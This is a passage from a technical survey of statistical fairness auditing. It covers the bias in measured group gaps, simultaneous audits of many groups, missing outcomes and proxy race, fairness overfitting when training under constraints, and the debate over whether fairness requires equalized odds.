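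More groups make the problem worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest rate that Fairlearn uses. They simulated about 5,000 people split evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six measures overstated the true differences. The size of the effect is easy to work out for the highest-minus-lowest difference if every group has a true rate of 0.80:

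| Groups | People per group | Average observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.28 |

Splitting the same people into more groups makes each group's estimated rate noisier and makes it more likely that at least one will be extreme by chance. A company may therefore measure a larger gap across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the model's true gaps are equal. The bias in the measured gap also depends on group size, because a few very small groups can produce more bias than many medium-sized ones.

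Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the rates across groups, because its bias has a simple formula:

average observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

The sampling variance of a rate r based on n people is about r(1 − r)/n. The correction subtracts the groups' average sampling variance from the observed variance of their rates and replaces any negative result with zero. Statisticians have used it since the 1950s to separate real differences from noise. With two groups, it is equivalent to subtracting the sampling variance of the difference from the squared difference. The lender's gap in true positive rates is 0.15, which gives a squared gap of 0.0225. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0031 leaves 0.0194, or a corrected gap of 0.139.

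Putting an interval around the corrected variance turned out to be harder. A common tool is the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the original sample, with replacement, and looks at how much the estimate varies between them. But redrawing adds a second layer of chance on top of the one already in the data, so a rate in a bootstrap sample has almost twice the sampling variance of the original rate. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the larger amount,

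2r(1 − r)/n − r(1 − r)/n²

and call the result the double-corrected estimator. They checked how often a 95% interval contained the true variance, using 100 groups, about 5,000 people and 1,000 simulations per scenario.

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, 50 people per group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, 10 to 90 people per group | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
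| Unequal rates, 50 people per group | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, 10 to 90 people per group | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros are the most worrying entries. In every simulation where the model treated all groups identically, the standard method produced a difference that appeared statistically significant.

They then trained a model on the Adult dataset, a set of 1994 US census records that researchers often use to predict who earns over $50,000. Uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates across race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the model was fair, because a real difference could easily go undetected in the smallest groups (the oldest age band made up 0.1% of the test data).

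The correction also doesn't solve the problem for equalized odds, which limits the largest gap between groups. Suppose 39 groups have a true positive rate of 0.80 and one has 0.40. The standard deviation across groups is only 0.06, but the fairness gap is 0.40. The variance is a good measure of how uneven a model is in general, but it can stay small even when the model treats one group badly.

### Auditing many groups at once

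An auditor who wants to find which group a classifier treats unfairly has to test each group separately, and some fairly treated groups will fail by chance. Testing 50 fairly treated groups at the usual 5% level produces 2.5 false alarms on average.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) give two procedures, one for certifying groups and one for flagging them. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so certification has the stricter guarantee that all the bounds it issues are correct simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

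The certification procedure uses the bootstrap. In each redrawn dataset, it compares every group's disparity with the original estimate and records the largest deviation. After several hundred repetitions, a high percentile of these maxima gives a margin that covers all the groups at once. Cherian and Candès weight the deviations by group size, so that a group's margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Without the weights, the smallest groups would determine the maximum, and large groups would get uselessly wide margins too.

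The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 84% of runs with 100 people and 88% of runs with 1,600. The share of qualifying groups that the procedure could certify rose from 15% to 74% over the same range.

Flagging limits the expected share of flags that are false. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a disparity at least this large if the true disparity were within the tolerance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995, then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 50 groups and a permitted share of 10%, the limit is 0.002 for the smallest p-value and 0.02 for the tenth smallest. The auditor finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that group and all those before it.

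Cherian and Candès applied this to ProPublica's COMPAS data on 6,781 defendants, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. Among black defendants, the flags were mostly on the younger ones, which a comparison by race alone couldn't have revealed. On average, about 90% of such flags should be correct.

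Neither procedure helps much when a group is very small. *Fairness Theatre*, a 2026 audit of ways to correct an early-warning system, used 5,000 bootstrap samples to put intervals around the rates for 42 people of unknown gender. After one of the corrections, their true positive rate was 0.667 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.88) and their false positive rate was 0.292 (0.12 to 0.48).

The ordinary interval formula also fails for smaller groups. If a sample contains five repayers from a group and the lender approves all five, r(1 − r)/n is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width around a rate of 1. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) switch to a Bayesian calculation when any of the four counts in a comparison is below 30. The calculation starts with all possible rates equally likely and updates on the data. For five approvals out of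 five, it gives an interval from 0.54 to nearly 1.

The Bayesian rule also applies to the lender's true positive gap, since the smallest count is 28, the number of refused repayers in group B. The resulting interval is about 0.05 to 0.26, almost the same as before, so the choice of method hardly matters at this sample size.

Ferrara and colleagues also worked out how small a group can be before no result could prove a disadvantage. They did this for demographic parity, at the 5% level:

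- If the classifier refuses 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 6 refusals.
- If it refuses half, a group of 10 needs at least 9.
- If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, and the classifier has to refuse all of them.

Equal opportunity uses only the members with Y = 1, so a group has to be larger still. Groups in common research datasets are far too small once several attributes are combined. In the experiments in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a training sample of 4,522 people from the Adult data, divided by four attributes at a time, gives 228 subgroups with an average of 20 people, of whom only 5 have a positive outcome. A larger sample of 25,000 from a census survey on health coverage, divided by three attributes, gives 71 subgroups with an average of 104 positive outcomes.

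The significant excess, a score proposed in the same 2026 paper, counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. It is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The lender's true positive gap of 0.15 ± 0.11 has an excess of 0.04. Averaging the excess over all subgroups gives one number for comparing models, which, unlike a list of passes and failures, partly reflects the size of the violations.

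A score of zero means only that the data are insufficient to establish a violation. On a small German credit dataset, almost no subgroup's true positive gap was statistically certain, even though the model was trained without any fairness constraint. The score also gives companies an incentive to collect less data or divide people into finer groups, since either widens the intervals and can lower the score.

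A shortage of data protects the company if the auditor has to prove a violation, but counts against the company if it has to prove that its gap is within the tolerance. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes how to build fairness metrics from hypothesis tests in a way that encourages companies to gather more data, and reports experiments in which they do so. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems better for small minorities, although some groups are so small that even a perfectly fair company couldn't pass.

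### When outcomes are missing

The effort of finding out true outcomes often limits the sample size. In medicine, an expert may need 2 to 15 minutes to label an image, so a hospital can have predictions for a huge number of patients but confirmed diagnoses for only a few hundred.

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use both kinds of patient. Their method, Infairness, has two steps. Within each group, it uses the labelled patients to model the chance that Y = 1, given the classifier's score and any other useful facts. It then applies this model to the unlabelled patients, so that someone with a 70% chance of having the disease counts as 0.7 of a true case. If m is this chance, a group's estimated true positive rate is

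(sum of m over unlabelled patients with Ŷ = 1)/(sum of m over all unlabelled patients)

and the true positive gap is the difference between two such rates.

A bad model of Y could bias the estimate, a weakness of an earlier method that assumes a particular relationship between scores and outcomes. Gao and Gronsbell avoid this by always including the score and the yes/no decision among the model's inputs. The fitting procedure then makes the model's errors average out among patients with the same decision, so the estimate converges to the right value even if the model is otherwise wrong.

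In two audits, of health records and medical images, the method cut the variance by about half compared with using the labelled patients alone. Doubling the number of labels would have the same effect. For an interval like the lender's, this would reduce the margin from 0.11 to 0.08.

But the labelled patients must be a random sample. A hospital can arrange this by choosing records at random for review, but a lender can't, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Collecting more data on the borrowers it accepted won't fix that.

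### When group membership is missing

Many companies don't record race, sometimes because the law discourages it, so auditors guess it from other information. In the US, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group.

Even a fairly accurate guess of people's groups can distort the measured gap. Suppose the auditor guesses the group correctly for 90% of the lender's repayers in each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The people labelled as group B then consist of 72 actual members and 60 people from group A. Their approval rate is 0.72 instead of 0.65, and the measured gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.08.

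Mistakes can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose the 60 mislabelled people from group A live in poorer neighborhoods, where the lender approves only half of them. The true rates are still 0.80 and 0.65, but the measured gap is 0.25. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns about this sort of error, which varies with geography and income, and concludes that guessed race isn't just a noisy version of actual race. It recommends treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

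The guesses tend to be worst for the smallest groups, where an audit most needs them. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports how well BISG ranks members of a group above non-members, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. BISG scored above 0.9 for most groups but only 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest. The paper derives formulas for the resulting bias, which an auditor can use to see how far the true disparity might be from the measured one.

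Keeping each person's group probabilities is usually better than assigning everyone to their most likely group. If nobody in the data is more than 50% likely to belong to group B, assigning people this way puts everyone in group A, and any classifier passes. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that fairness towards guessed groups doesn't imply fairness towards the real ones. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested keeping the probabilities on 30,162 people from the Adult data, where the true race was available for comparison. For the contrast between racial groups that the data identified best, the estimated difference in the rate of high income was 0.034 ± 0.017, and the true difference was 0.028. This test measured a disparity in outcomes, but error rates are harder to estimate because they also require Y.

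Another option is to combine two incomplete datasets. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census records occupation and ethnicity. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, list the joint distributions that fit both datasets, calculate the disparity under each, and report the range. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes/no variables, the range always contained the true disparity.

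The midpoint was much less reliable. For the difference in approval rates, the average over the compatible distributions was almost unbiased, but its error had a spread of about 0.15, as large as the lender's fairness gap. Ramineni and colleagues tested only approval rates. For equalized odds, the auditor would also need to link the true outcome to group membership, and neither the bank's data nor the census data is enough for that alone.

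## Why a model that is fair on its training data may not be fair on new people

If a developer trains a model to have equal error rates on a dataset, measuring the fairness gap on that same dataset usually underestimates it. Training selects the model because its error rates match for those people, and they match partly by luck. Testing the finished model on a fresh sample avoids this problem, because each cell's measured rate is then right on average. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained small neural networks until the fairness gap on the training data was 0.001. On new data from the same source, the gap was 0.275.

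### Training under a fairness constraint

The networks in that experiment came from the training algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. It searches a family of classifiers, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and random mixtures of them. It looks for the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data while keeping every cell's deviation from the overall rate for the same outcome within its tolerance.

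Standard learning software can minimize errors, but it has no setting for a constraint of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues therefore attach a penalty λ to each comparison and work with the total

error rate + sum of λ × (deviation − tolerance)

They treat the problem as a game in which two parts of the algorithm are the players. One player chooses the classifier to minimize the total, and the other sets the penalties, up to a fixed maximum, to maximize it. The penalty player raises the total most by penalizing the comparison that exceeds its tolerance by the most, so the classifier player has to reduce that deviation. When neither player can gain by changing its choice, the classifier is the most accurate one that meets the constraints, apart from a small error due to the maximum on the penalties.

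The algorithm approaches this point in rounds. Each round sets the penalties according to how far earlier classifiers exceeded the tolerances, trains a new classifier with those penalties, and measures its deviations. The penalties enter the training as weights on people. For someone in group a with outcome y, the cost of a positive decision changes by

λ_ya/(cell's share of the data) − (sum of λ over groups for outcome y)/(outcome's share of the data)

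Here λ_ya is positive if the cell's rate is too high and negative if it is too low.

Suppose the lender approves too few of group B's repayers, and λ is −0.05 for the cell containing those repayers and zero elsewhere. The cell makes up 6.7% of the data, and all repayers make up 56.7%. Wrongly refusing a repayer in group B then counts as 1.66 errors instead of 1, and refusing one in group A counts as 0.91. These weights are the only information about fairness that the learning software needs.

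A large enough penalty makes a person's weight negative, and the algorithm then trains as if that person had the opposite outcome. For repayers in group A, this would happen with a penalty above 0.567. The algorithm can therefore equalize the rates by making more errors about one group as well as by making fewer about the other.

At the end, the algorithm keeps the classifiers from all rounds and picks one at random for each applicant. Unlike post-processing, it doesn't need to know the applicant's group to make a decision. A lender that objects to random decisions can instead try a grid of penalties and keep the best single classifier, possibly with lower accuracy or a small violation of equalized odds. The grid search is practical only with few groups, since equalized odds with four groups requires searching over six penalties.

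Agarwal and colleagues also proved a guarantee for new people. With high probability, for most common families of classifiers, the error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the size of the training sample. Each cell's deviation exceeds its tolerance by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of people in the cell. The constants depend on how flexible the family of classifiers is.

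For a sample like the lender's, this guarantee is almost useless. Group B has 80 repayers, and the theorem's allowance for sampling error in that cell is above 0.5 even before it accounts for the family's flexibility. The method did much better in experiments than the guarantee would suggest. On four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, it substantially reduced the gap on a held-out quarter of the data, in most cases with little loss of accuracy. These datasets were fairly large for the models used, which were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees.

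### Twenty-five records in the rarest cell

Chang and Shokri made the conditions much harder. They generated 2,500 artificial records with two features each and assigned 20% of the records to a minority group. Half of the majority records had Y = 0, but only 10% of the minority records did. They trained neural networks with three small hidden layers on half of the records, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 30 random splits.

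| Tolerance in training | Gap on training data | Gap on test data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.373 | 0.430 | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.332 | 87.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.283 | 84.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.275 | 83.8% |

The constraint reduced the test gap from 0.430 to 0.275, but a developer who checked only the training data would have thought the problem was solved. The usual check for overfitting, which compares overall accuracy on training and test data, would not have revealed the problem either, because the two accuracies were close (84.5% and 83.8% with the tightest tolerance).

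The accuracy in each cell shows where the difference arises. (These figures come from a separate set of runs, so the gaps differ slightly from those above.)

| Cell | Training records | No constraint: training, test | Tolerance 0.001: training, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, Y = 0 | 25 | 47.8%, 41.6% | 81.2%, 53.8% |
| Majority, Y = 0 | 500 | 85.1%, 84.6% | 81.3%, 80.9% |
| Minority, Y = 1 | 225 | 85.8%, 85.1% | 86.6%, 83.8% |
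| Majority, Y = 1 | 500 | 89.2%, 89.0% | 86.8%, 86.4% |

In the rarest cell, accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on the training data but by only 12 on the test data. In the three larger cells, training and test accuracy stayed within three points of each other.

With 25 records in the rare cell, each one changes the cell's error rate by four percentage points, so a network only has to get about eight more of them right to close the gap. It can do this by learning a general pattern or by bending its decision boundary around eight individual records. A general pattern is hard to find because the rare records overlap heavily with the minority's Y = 1 records, which outnumber them nine to one. The algorithm's weights also push the network towards memorizing. The rare cell makes up 2% of the data, so a penalty of 0.1 raises the weight of an error there from 1 to about 5.8. New records from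 the cell rarely fall in the small regions around the memorized records, so the network classifies them much as before.

Chang and Shokri measured memorization as the difference in a network's loss on a record with and without that record in the training data. The constraint roughly doubled this difference in the rare cell and barely changed it elsewhere.

When they constrained only the errors among records with Y = 1, where the smaller cell had 225 training records, the test accuracies were 89.7% for the minority and 91.3% for the majority. When they constrained only the errors among records with Y = 0, the test accuracies were 54.5% and 82.9%. So the same algorithm and kind of network produced a small or a large gap depending on the size of the cells.

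The test gap of 0.275 is a rough estimate, because all 30 splits reuse the same 50 or so records in the rare cell. But chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference of 27 points.

The effect also appeared on real data but was smaller. Chang and Shokri trained decision trees up to ten levels deep and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Data and groups | Test gap without a constraint | Training gap, tolerance 0.001 | Test gap, tolerance 0.001 |
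|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, by age | 0.074 | 0.001 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.133 | 0.002 | 0.067 |
| COMPAS, by gender | 0.107 | 0.001 | 0.080 |
| Law school, by race | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Law school, by gender | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

The constraint reduced the test gap in all five cases but never brought it close to 0.001. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 changed the test gap by at most 0.008, so it mainly reduced the gap on the training data. Some of the remaining test gap is probably sampling error. In the bank data, for example, the rarest cell had only about 85 people in each half, few enough for chance alone to produce an apparent gap of several hundredths.

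Simpler models stayed fair on new people more reliably. In the law school data by race, about 5% of the students had the rarer outcome. With trees of depth ten, the constrained model's test accuracy for these students was 23.3% in the non-white group and 11.8% in the white group. With trees of depth five, it was 13.3% and 13.1%. But the constraint narrowed the gap in the shallower trees mainly by lowering accuracy for these non-white students, from 33.4% to 13.3%, while accuracy for the white students rose only from 9.2% to 13.1%.

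Post-processing also narrows the test gap but lowers accuracy. Applied to the unconstrained networks in the artificial data, it left a test gap of only about 0.07, compared with 0.30 for constrained training in the same set of runs. It narrowed the gap by cutting the majority's test accuracy for Y = 0 from 84.7% to 47.9%. Overall accuracy was about 72%, compared with 84% for constrained training.

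### More flexible models allow larger hidden gaps

Choosing among many classifiers makes it more likely that an unfair one will appear fair by chance. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of repayers in group A and 65% in group B, and the lender has data on 80 repayers in group B. If group A's rate is measured exactly, the classifier has about a 4% chance of appearing to meet a tolerance of 0.05, so an auditor who tests only this classifier will probably notice the gap. But if a developer can choose from 100 such classifiers whose decisions are unrelated, the chance that at least one appears to meet the tolerance is about 98%. Training under a fairness constraint rejects the classifiers that miss the tolerance on the training data and keeps those that meet it, including any that do so by chance.

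Woodworth and colleagues proved a bound that includes this effect. If P is the rarest cell's share of the population, then with probability at least 1 − η, the fairness gap of the trained classifier is at most

tolerance in training + constant × √((VC dimension + ln(1/η))/(n × P))

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of people for whom the family contains a classifier for every possible combination of decisions. For linear classifiers with two features it is 3, because a straight line can separate three points in every possible way but can't do this for any four. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, so the bound is useless for them unless the dataset is also enormous.

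An upper bound doesn't show that the gap ever gets this large, so Woodworth and colleagues also constructed a family of classifiers and a population to test. In this example, with probability at least one half, training selects a classifier whose population gap increases with the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. The example is specially built, but it shows that no general upper bound can avoid depending on the family's flexibility.

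### Correcting the model on fresh data

Their remedy is to split the data in two. The developer first trains a model on one half, with a tolerance about as large as the sampling error in the rarest cell, then post-processes the model's decisions using only the other half.

For two groups, post-processing has only four numbers to choose, so there is little room for a lucky match. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the final gap is at most

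constant × √(ln(1/η)/(n × P))

which no longer contains the VC dimension. The flexibility of the model still affects accuracy. To come within ε of the error rate of the best fair classifier in the family, and to have a gap of at most δ, the developer needs a number of people proportional to

(VC dimension/ε² + 1/δ²)/P

An auditor needs on the order of 1/δ² examples just to detect a gap of δ, so no method could improve much on the 1/δ² part except by reducing the constant.

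The first step is still necessary because post-processing is sure to cause little loss of accuracy only when the gap is already small. Finding the best model in the first step can take an impractical amount of computing time, so a developer will usually have to settle for an approximation. This reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken the guarantee on the gap, which holds for any model that was finished before the second half of the data was used.

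Fresh data matter even for simple post-processing. Chang and Shokri computed their correction on the training data, where the unconstrained networks were 52% accurate in the rarest cell. The networks were only 39% accurate in that cell on new data, so the correction was based on too high an accuracy rate.

Splitting the data also leaves less of it for the correction. If the lender uses half of its 1,200 applicants for the correction, that half contains about 40 repayers from group B, and the standard error of their true positive rate is about 0.075. A gap of roughly that size could easily remain. The corrected decisions also depend on the applicant's group and on coin flips, which the lender may be unable or unwilling to use.

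In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) gave the classifier player and the penalty player separate datasets in the game between them. Memorizing the records in its own dataset doesn't help a network satisfy a constraint that the algorithm checks on different people. If the rates differ on the second dataset, the penalties keep rising until the network learns a pattern that holds there too.

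The second dataset can affect the result only through the penalties, one for each constraint. In the version that Cotter and colleagues analyzed first, the penalties can take only a limited set of values, and the first dataset alone determines which model goes with each value. The second dataset only selects a model from this fixed list, so the bound on the difference between the second dataset and the population grows with the number of constraints but not with the size of the network. The bound also grows with the most one person can contribute to a constraint, which is about 1/P in a cell with share P. This is 15 for group B's repayers, so rare cells remain a problem.

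The experiments used a simpler algorithm without a proven guarantee. Cotter and colleagues compared it with a version that used all the data for both players, so each version had the same total number of people to learn from. They averaged the results over 100 runs. Two of the constraints concerned error rates:

| Data and constraint | Data for the two players | Violation on new data | Error rate on new data |
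|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, true positive rates | Shared | 0.038 | 35.3% |
| COMPAS, true positive rates | Separate | 0.004 | 37.8% |
| Crime in US communities, false positive rates | Shared | 0.022 | 17.3% |
| Crime in US communities, false positive rates | Separate | −0.008 | 19.9% |

(A negative violation means that the model met the limit with room to spare.)

The COMPAS constraint, a one-sided form of equal opportunity, required the true positive rates of Black, white, female and male defendants each to be at most 5% above the overall rate. A network trained without any constraint exceeded this limit by only 0.004 on its training data, but by 0.046 on new data. With shared data, the constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct, and the violation on new data barely changed. With separate data, the penalty player could detect the violation.

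Separating the data raised the error by about 2.5 percentage points in both cases, mainly because the model itself could learn from only half of the people. On a fourth dataset, which Google used to match business listings, separating the data barely changed the violation (0.072 instead of 0.073). Cotter and colleagues chose networks larger than the tasks required because such networks overfit, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a well-chosen model.

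### Fairness overfitting and guarantees for a particular model

VC dimension describes a family of classifiers and doesn't account for the training method or the dataset. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tried to account for both. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS data in the ordinary way and with three methods that add a fairness penalty, then compared the disparity between men and women on training and test data. All four methods had a larger disparity on the test data, especially when there were few training records. Some of the fairness methods slightly reduced the difference between training and test, but others increased it, in some cases to twice the difference with ordinary training.

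Their bound for equalized odds replaces the VC dimension with mutual information, which measures how much the trained model reveals about its training data. A model that ignores the data has a mutual information of zero and can't overfit. The measure of unfairness is the sum of the gaps for the two outcomes, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. In the version that uses the whole training set at once, the expected difference between its test and training values is at most

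√(2n × average of 1/(people in the smallest cell + 2)² × mutual information)

The lender has 1,200 people, with 80 in the smallest of the four cells. If the model revealed only one bit of information about them, the bound would be about 0.50. It would be about 0.14 if the same number of people were spread evenly over the cells. The bound therefore depends heavily on balance, but it is far too loose for most practical models, which learn much more than one bit.

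Laakom and colleagues then derived a tighter version of the bound from the model's losses instead of its internal parameters. To compute it, they drew 21 datasets for each training size, split each one into training and test data in 50 ways, and trained a model on each split, which makes 1,050 models for one point on a graph. In these experiments, the bound followed the actual overfitting fairly closely. It's useful for studying a training method, but a lender could hardly compute it to certify a single model. A small difference between the fairness gaps on training and test data also doesn't mean that the model is fair, since both gaps could be large.

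Following the theory, they tried drawing half of each training batch from each group. (A batch is the small set of records that a network processes in one step.) On the COMPAS data, with gender as the attribute and 2,500 training records, this reduced the test disparity of one method from 0.026 to 0.003. With 250 records, that method's disparity fell only from 0.056 to 0.042. Another method's disparity fell only from 0.136 to 0.126, even with 2,500 records.

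These tests covered only demographic parity. The natural equivalent for equalized odds would be to balance all four cells, but if one cell had very few people, training would reuse their records repeatedly, which might encourage memorization. The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the bound depends on the number of people in each group, which balanced batches don't change. Balanced batches may work because they give a more accurate measurement of the disparity at each training step.

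In February 2026, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues presented a training algorithm in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*. It minimizes a weighted sum of two upper limits, one on the error rate among new people and one on the disparity, instead of minimizing errors and disparity on the training data. The finished model comes with a guarantee that doesn't require the developer to set aside data.

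The method starts with a large set of simple rules, each of which applies a threshold to one feature. Before looking at the data, the developer spreads weight over the rules, for example evenly. Training then shifts the weight towards rules that work well. For a rate q measured on m people, the true rate r satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) ≤ (shift + ln(2√m/η))/m

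The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights before and after training. It is zero if training leaves the weights unchanged and grows as the model adapts more to the data. The formula gives a lower and an upper limit for each group's rate. The largest gap these limits allow is the upper limit for one group minus the lower limit for the other.

For the lender's repayers, these limits are wide even when the shift is zero. At 95% confidence, group A's true positive rate could be as high as 0.86 and group B's as low as 0.44, so the guarantee rules out only gaps above 0.42. The ordinary interval for a finished classifier went up to 0.26. The PAC-Bayesian limit is higher because it holds for every model that training could have produced, including those that look fair by luck.

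On larger datasets, the guarantees were much closer to the measured values. In the main experiments, which concerned demographic parity, Bastian and colleagues obtained tight limits on census, criminal justice, credit and medical data. The one exception was the non-random version of the model on the medical data, which had the most features.

They had a good reason to develop a non-random version. Suppose one classifier approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, while another does the reverse. Each has the largest possible gap, but a lender that flips a coin to choose between them for each applicant approves half of each group and has a gap of zero. The same can happen with the mixtures that Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm produces. The guarantee on the gap then holds only if the lender draws a new classifier for each person. In the example above, a lender that drew one classifier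 and kept it would refuse everyone in one of the groups.

The method is also limited in that it covers only two groups and measures equalized odds by averaging the two gaps, weighted by how common each outcome is. In the law school data, the gap for the rarer outcome was about 0.115 after constrained training, but only 5% of students had that outcome, so the gap would add only 0.006 to the average. A developer who wants to protect people with the rarer outcome would need a separate guarantee for them.

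### When the population changes

All of these guarantees assume that new people come from the same population as the training data. If the population changes, equalized odds may or may not survive, depending on what changes. The rate in a cell is

sum over features x of (chance of approval at x) × (share of the cell with features x)

The classifier determines the first factor, and the second describes the people who share a group and an outcome. Neither factor depends on the base rate, which explains Asiaee and Aryan's result that changing the base rates alone does not change the error rates. The error rates can change if the features of people with the same group and outcome change.

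A drop in the base rate could come from either kind of change. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with a steady income. In both groups, half of the applicants have a steady income, and 80% of those repay, compared with 20% of the others. Equalized odds holds because both groups have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Group B's base rate then drops from 0.50 to 0.35 for one of two reasons.

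| Group B | Before | Fewer repayers, same features within each cell | Fewer steady incomes, same repayment rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Share with a steady income | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Repayment rate with a steady income | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

If the features within each cell stay the same, the lender still meets equalized odds, but its positive predictive value for group B falls to 0.68. If instead fewer people in group B have a steady income, and income predicts repayment as before, the predictive value stays at 0.80 but a fairness gap of 0.23 appears. The gap arises because more of group B's repayers now have irregular incomes, and the lender refuses all of them.

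The first pattern is more plausible when the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. An epidemic may make the disease more common without changing its symptoms. The second pattern is more plausible when the features help produce the outcome, as income affects loan repayment. Real changes often combine the two.

Other changes can break equalized odds. A credit bureau might start recording rent payments that are more common in one group, or applicants might learn which details improve their chances. Changing the definition of the outcome can have the same effect. If default meant being 30 days late instead of 90, some people who now count as repayers would count as defaulters, and they probably differ from both typical repayers and typical defaulters.

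Laakom and colleagues cite separate research on changes in features, in base rates and in the demographic mix, and point out that the assumptions behind this research may not hold in practice. A developer often can't tell from new applications alone which kind of change occurred, because the true outcomes are still unknown. Once some outcomes are available, the developer can use the second step of Woodworth and colleagues' procedure to recompute the correction from recent decisions, groups and outcomes. This is relatively easy because it doesn't require retraining the model, but for loans it can be slow because defaults take a long time to show.

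## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

A classifier can have unequal error rates even if its probabilities are accurate and it applies one threshold to everyone. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore deny that fairness requires equalized odds. Others think it does, or at least that a large fairness gap is a good reason to suspect unfairness. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to compare people who have the same outcome or people who look the same at the time of the decision. Both comparisons fit the principle of treating like cases alike, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, so the principle can't settle the disagreement.

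### The case for comparing people by outcome

Equalized odds is probably most appealing in a criminal court. Suppose two innocent defendants face the same charge, and one is more likely to be convicted because courts tend to have misleading evidence about people of that defendant's race. Most people would find this unfair even if the judge weighed the evidence correctly. Equalized odds applies the same reasoning to loans, jobs and bail. For example, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same risk of refusal in every group.

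Predictions are uncertain, and Hardt and colleagues argue, as Cole did in 1973, that the decision maker should bear the burden of mistakes. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to study a small group. If it can't identify the good borrowers there, it may refuse most of the group, and the applicants can do nothing about it. Equal opportunity shifts the burden of these mistakes to the lender. Equalized odds gives the lender a stronger incentive to predict better, because its loss from predicting a small group badly is not proportional to the group's size. In the loan example where both groups lose accuracy, 62 of the 68 extra errors are in group A. All 62 would disappear if the lender could predict group B well enough to reach rates of 0.80 and 0.20 there too.

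However, some good borrowers are also harmed. Until the lender's predictions improve, about 74 of them in group A lose their loans, and they can't collect better data about group B themselves.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018) connects equalized odds to the philosophy of John Rawls. Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Economists express this by dividing the influences on a person's life into "effort", which is everything the person can fairly be held responsible for, and "circumstance", which is everything else. Opportunity is equal if, at each level of effort, benefits have the same distribution in all circumstances.

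To apply this to a classifier, Heidari and colleagues treat the group as circumstance and the true outcome Y as effort, and define a person's advantage as Ŷ − Y. For a lender, this is −1 for a repayer it refuses, 1 for a defaulter it approves, and 0 for anyone it judges correctly. Under these definitions, Rawlsian equality of opportunity is equivalent to equalized odds. Repayers can only have an advantage of −1 or 0, so the distribution is the same in every group exactly when the true positive rates match. Defaulters can only have an advantage of 0 or 1, so their distribution is the same in every group exactly when the false positive rates match.

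The result assumes that everyone with the same outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that this can easily be false, since outcomes may be "tainted by past injustices". Under other assumptions, the same definition leads to other criteria, such as demographic parity if everyone is equally deserving whatever their outcome.

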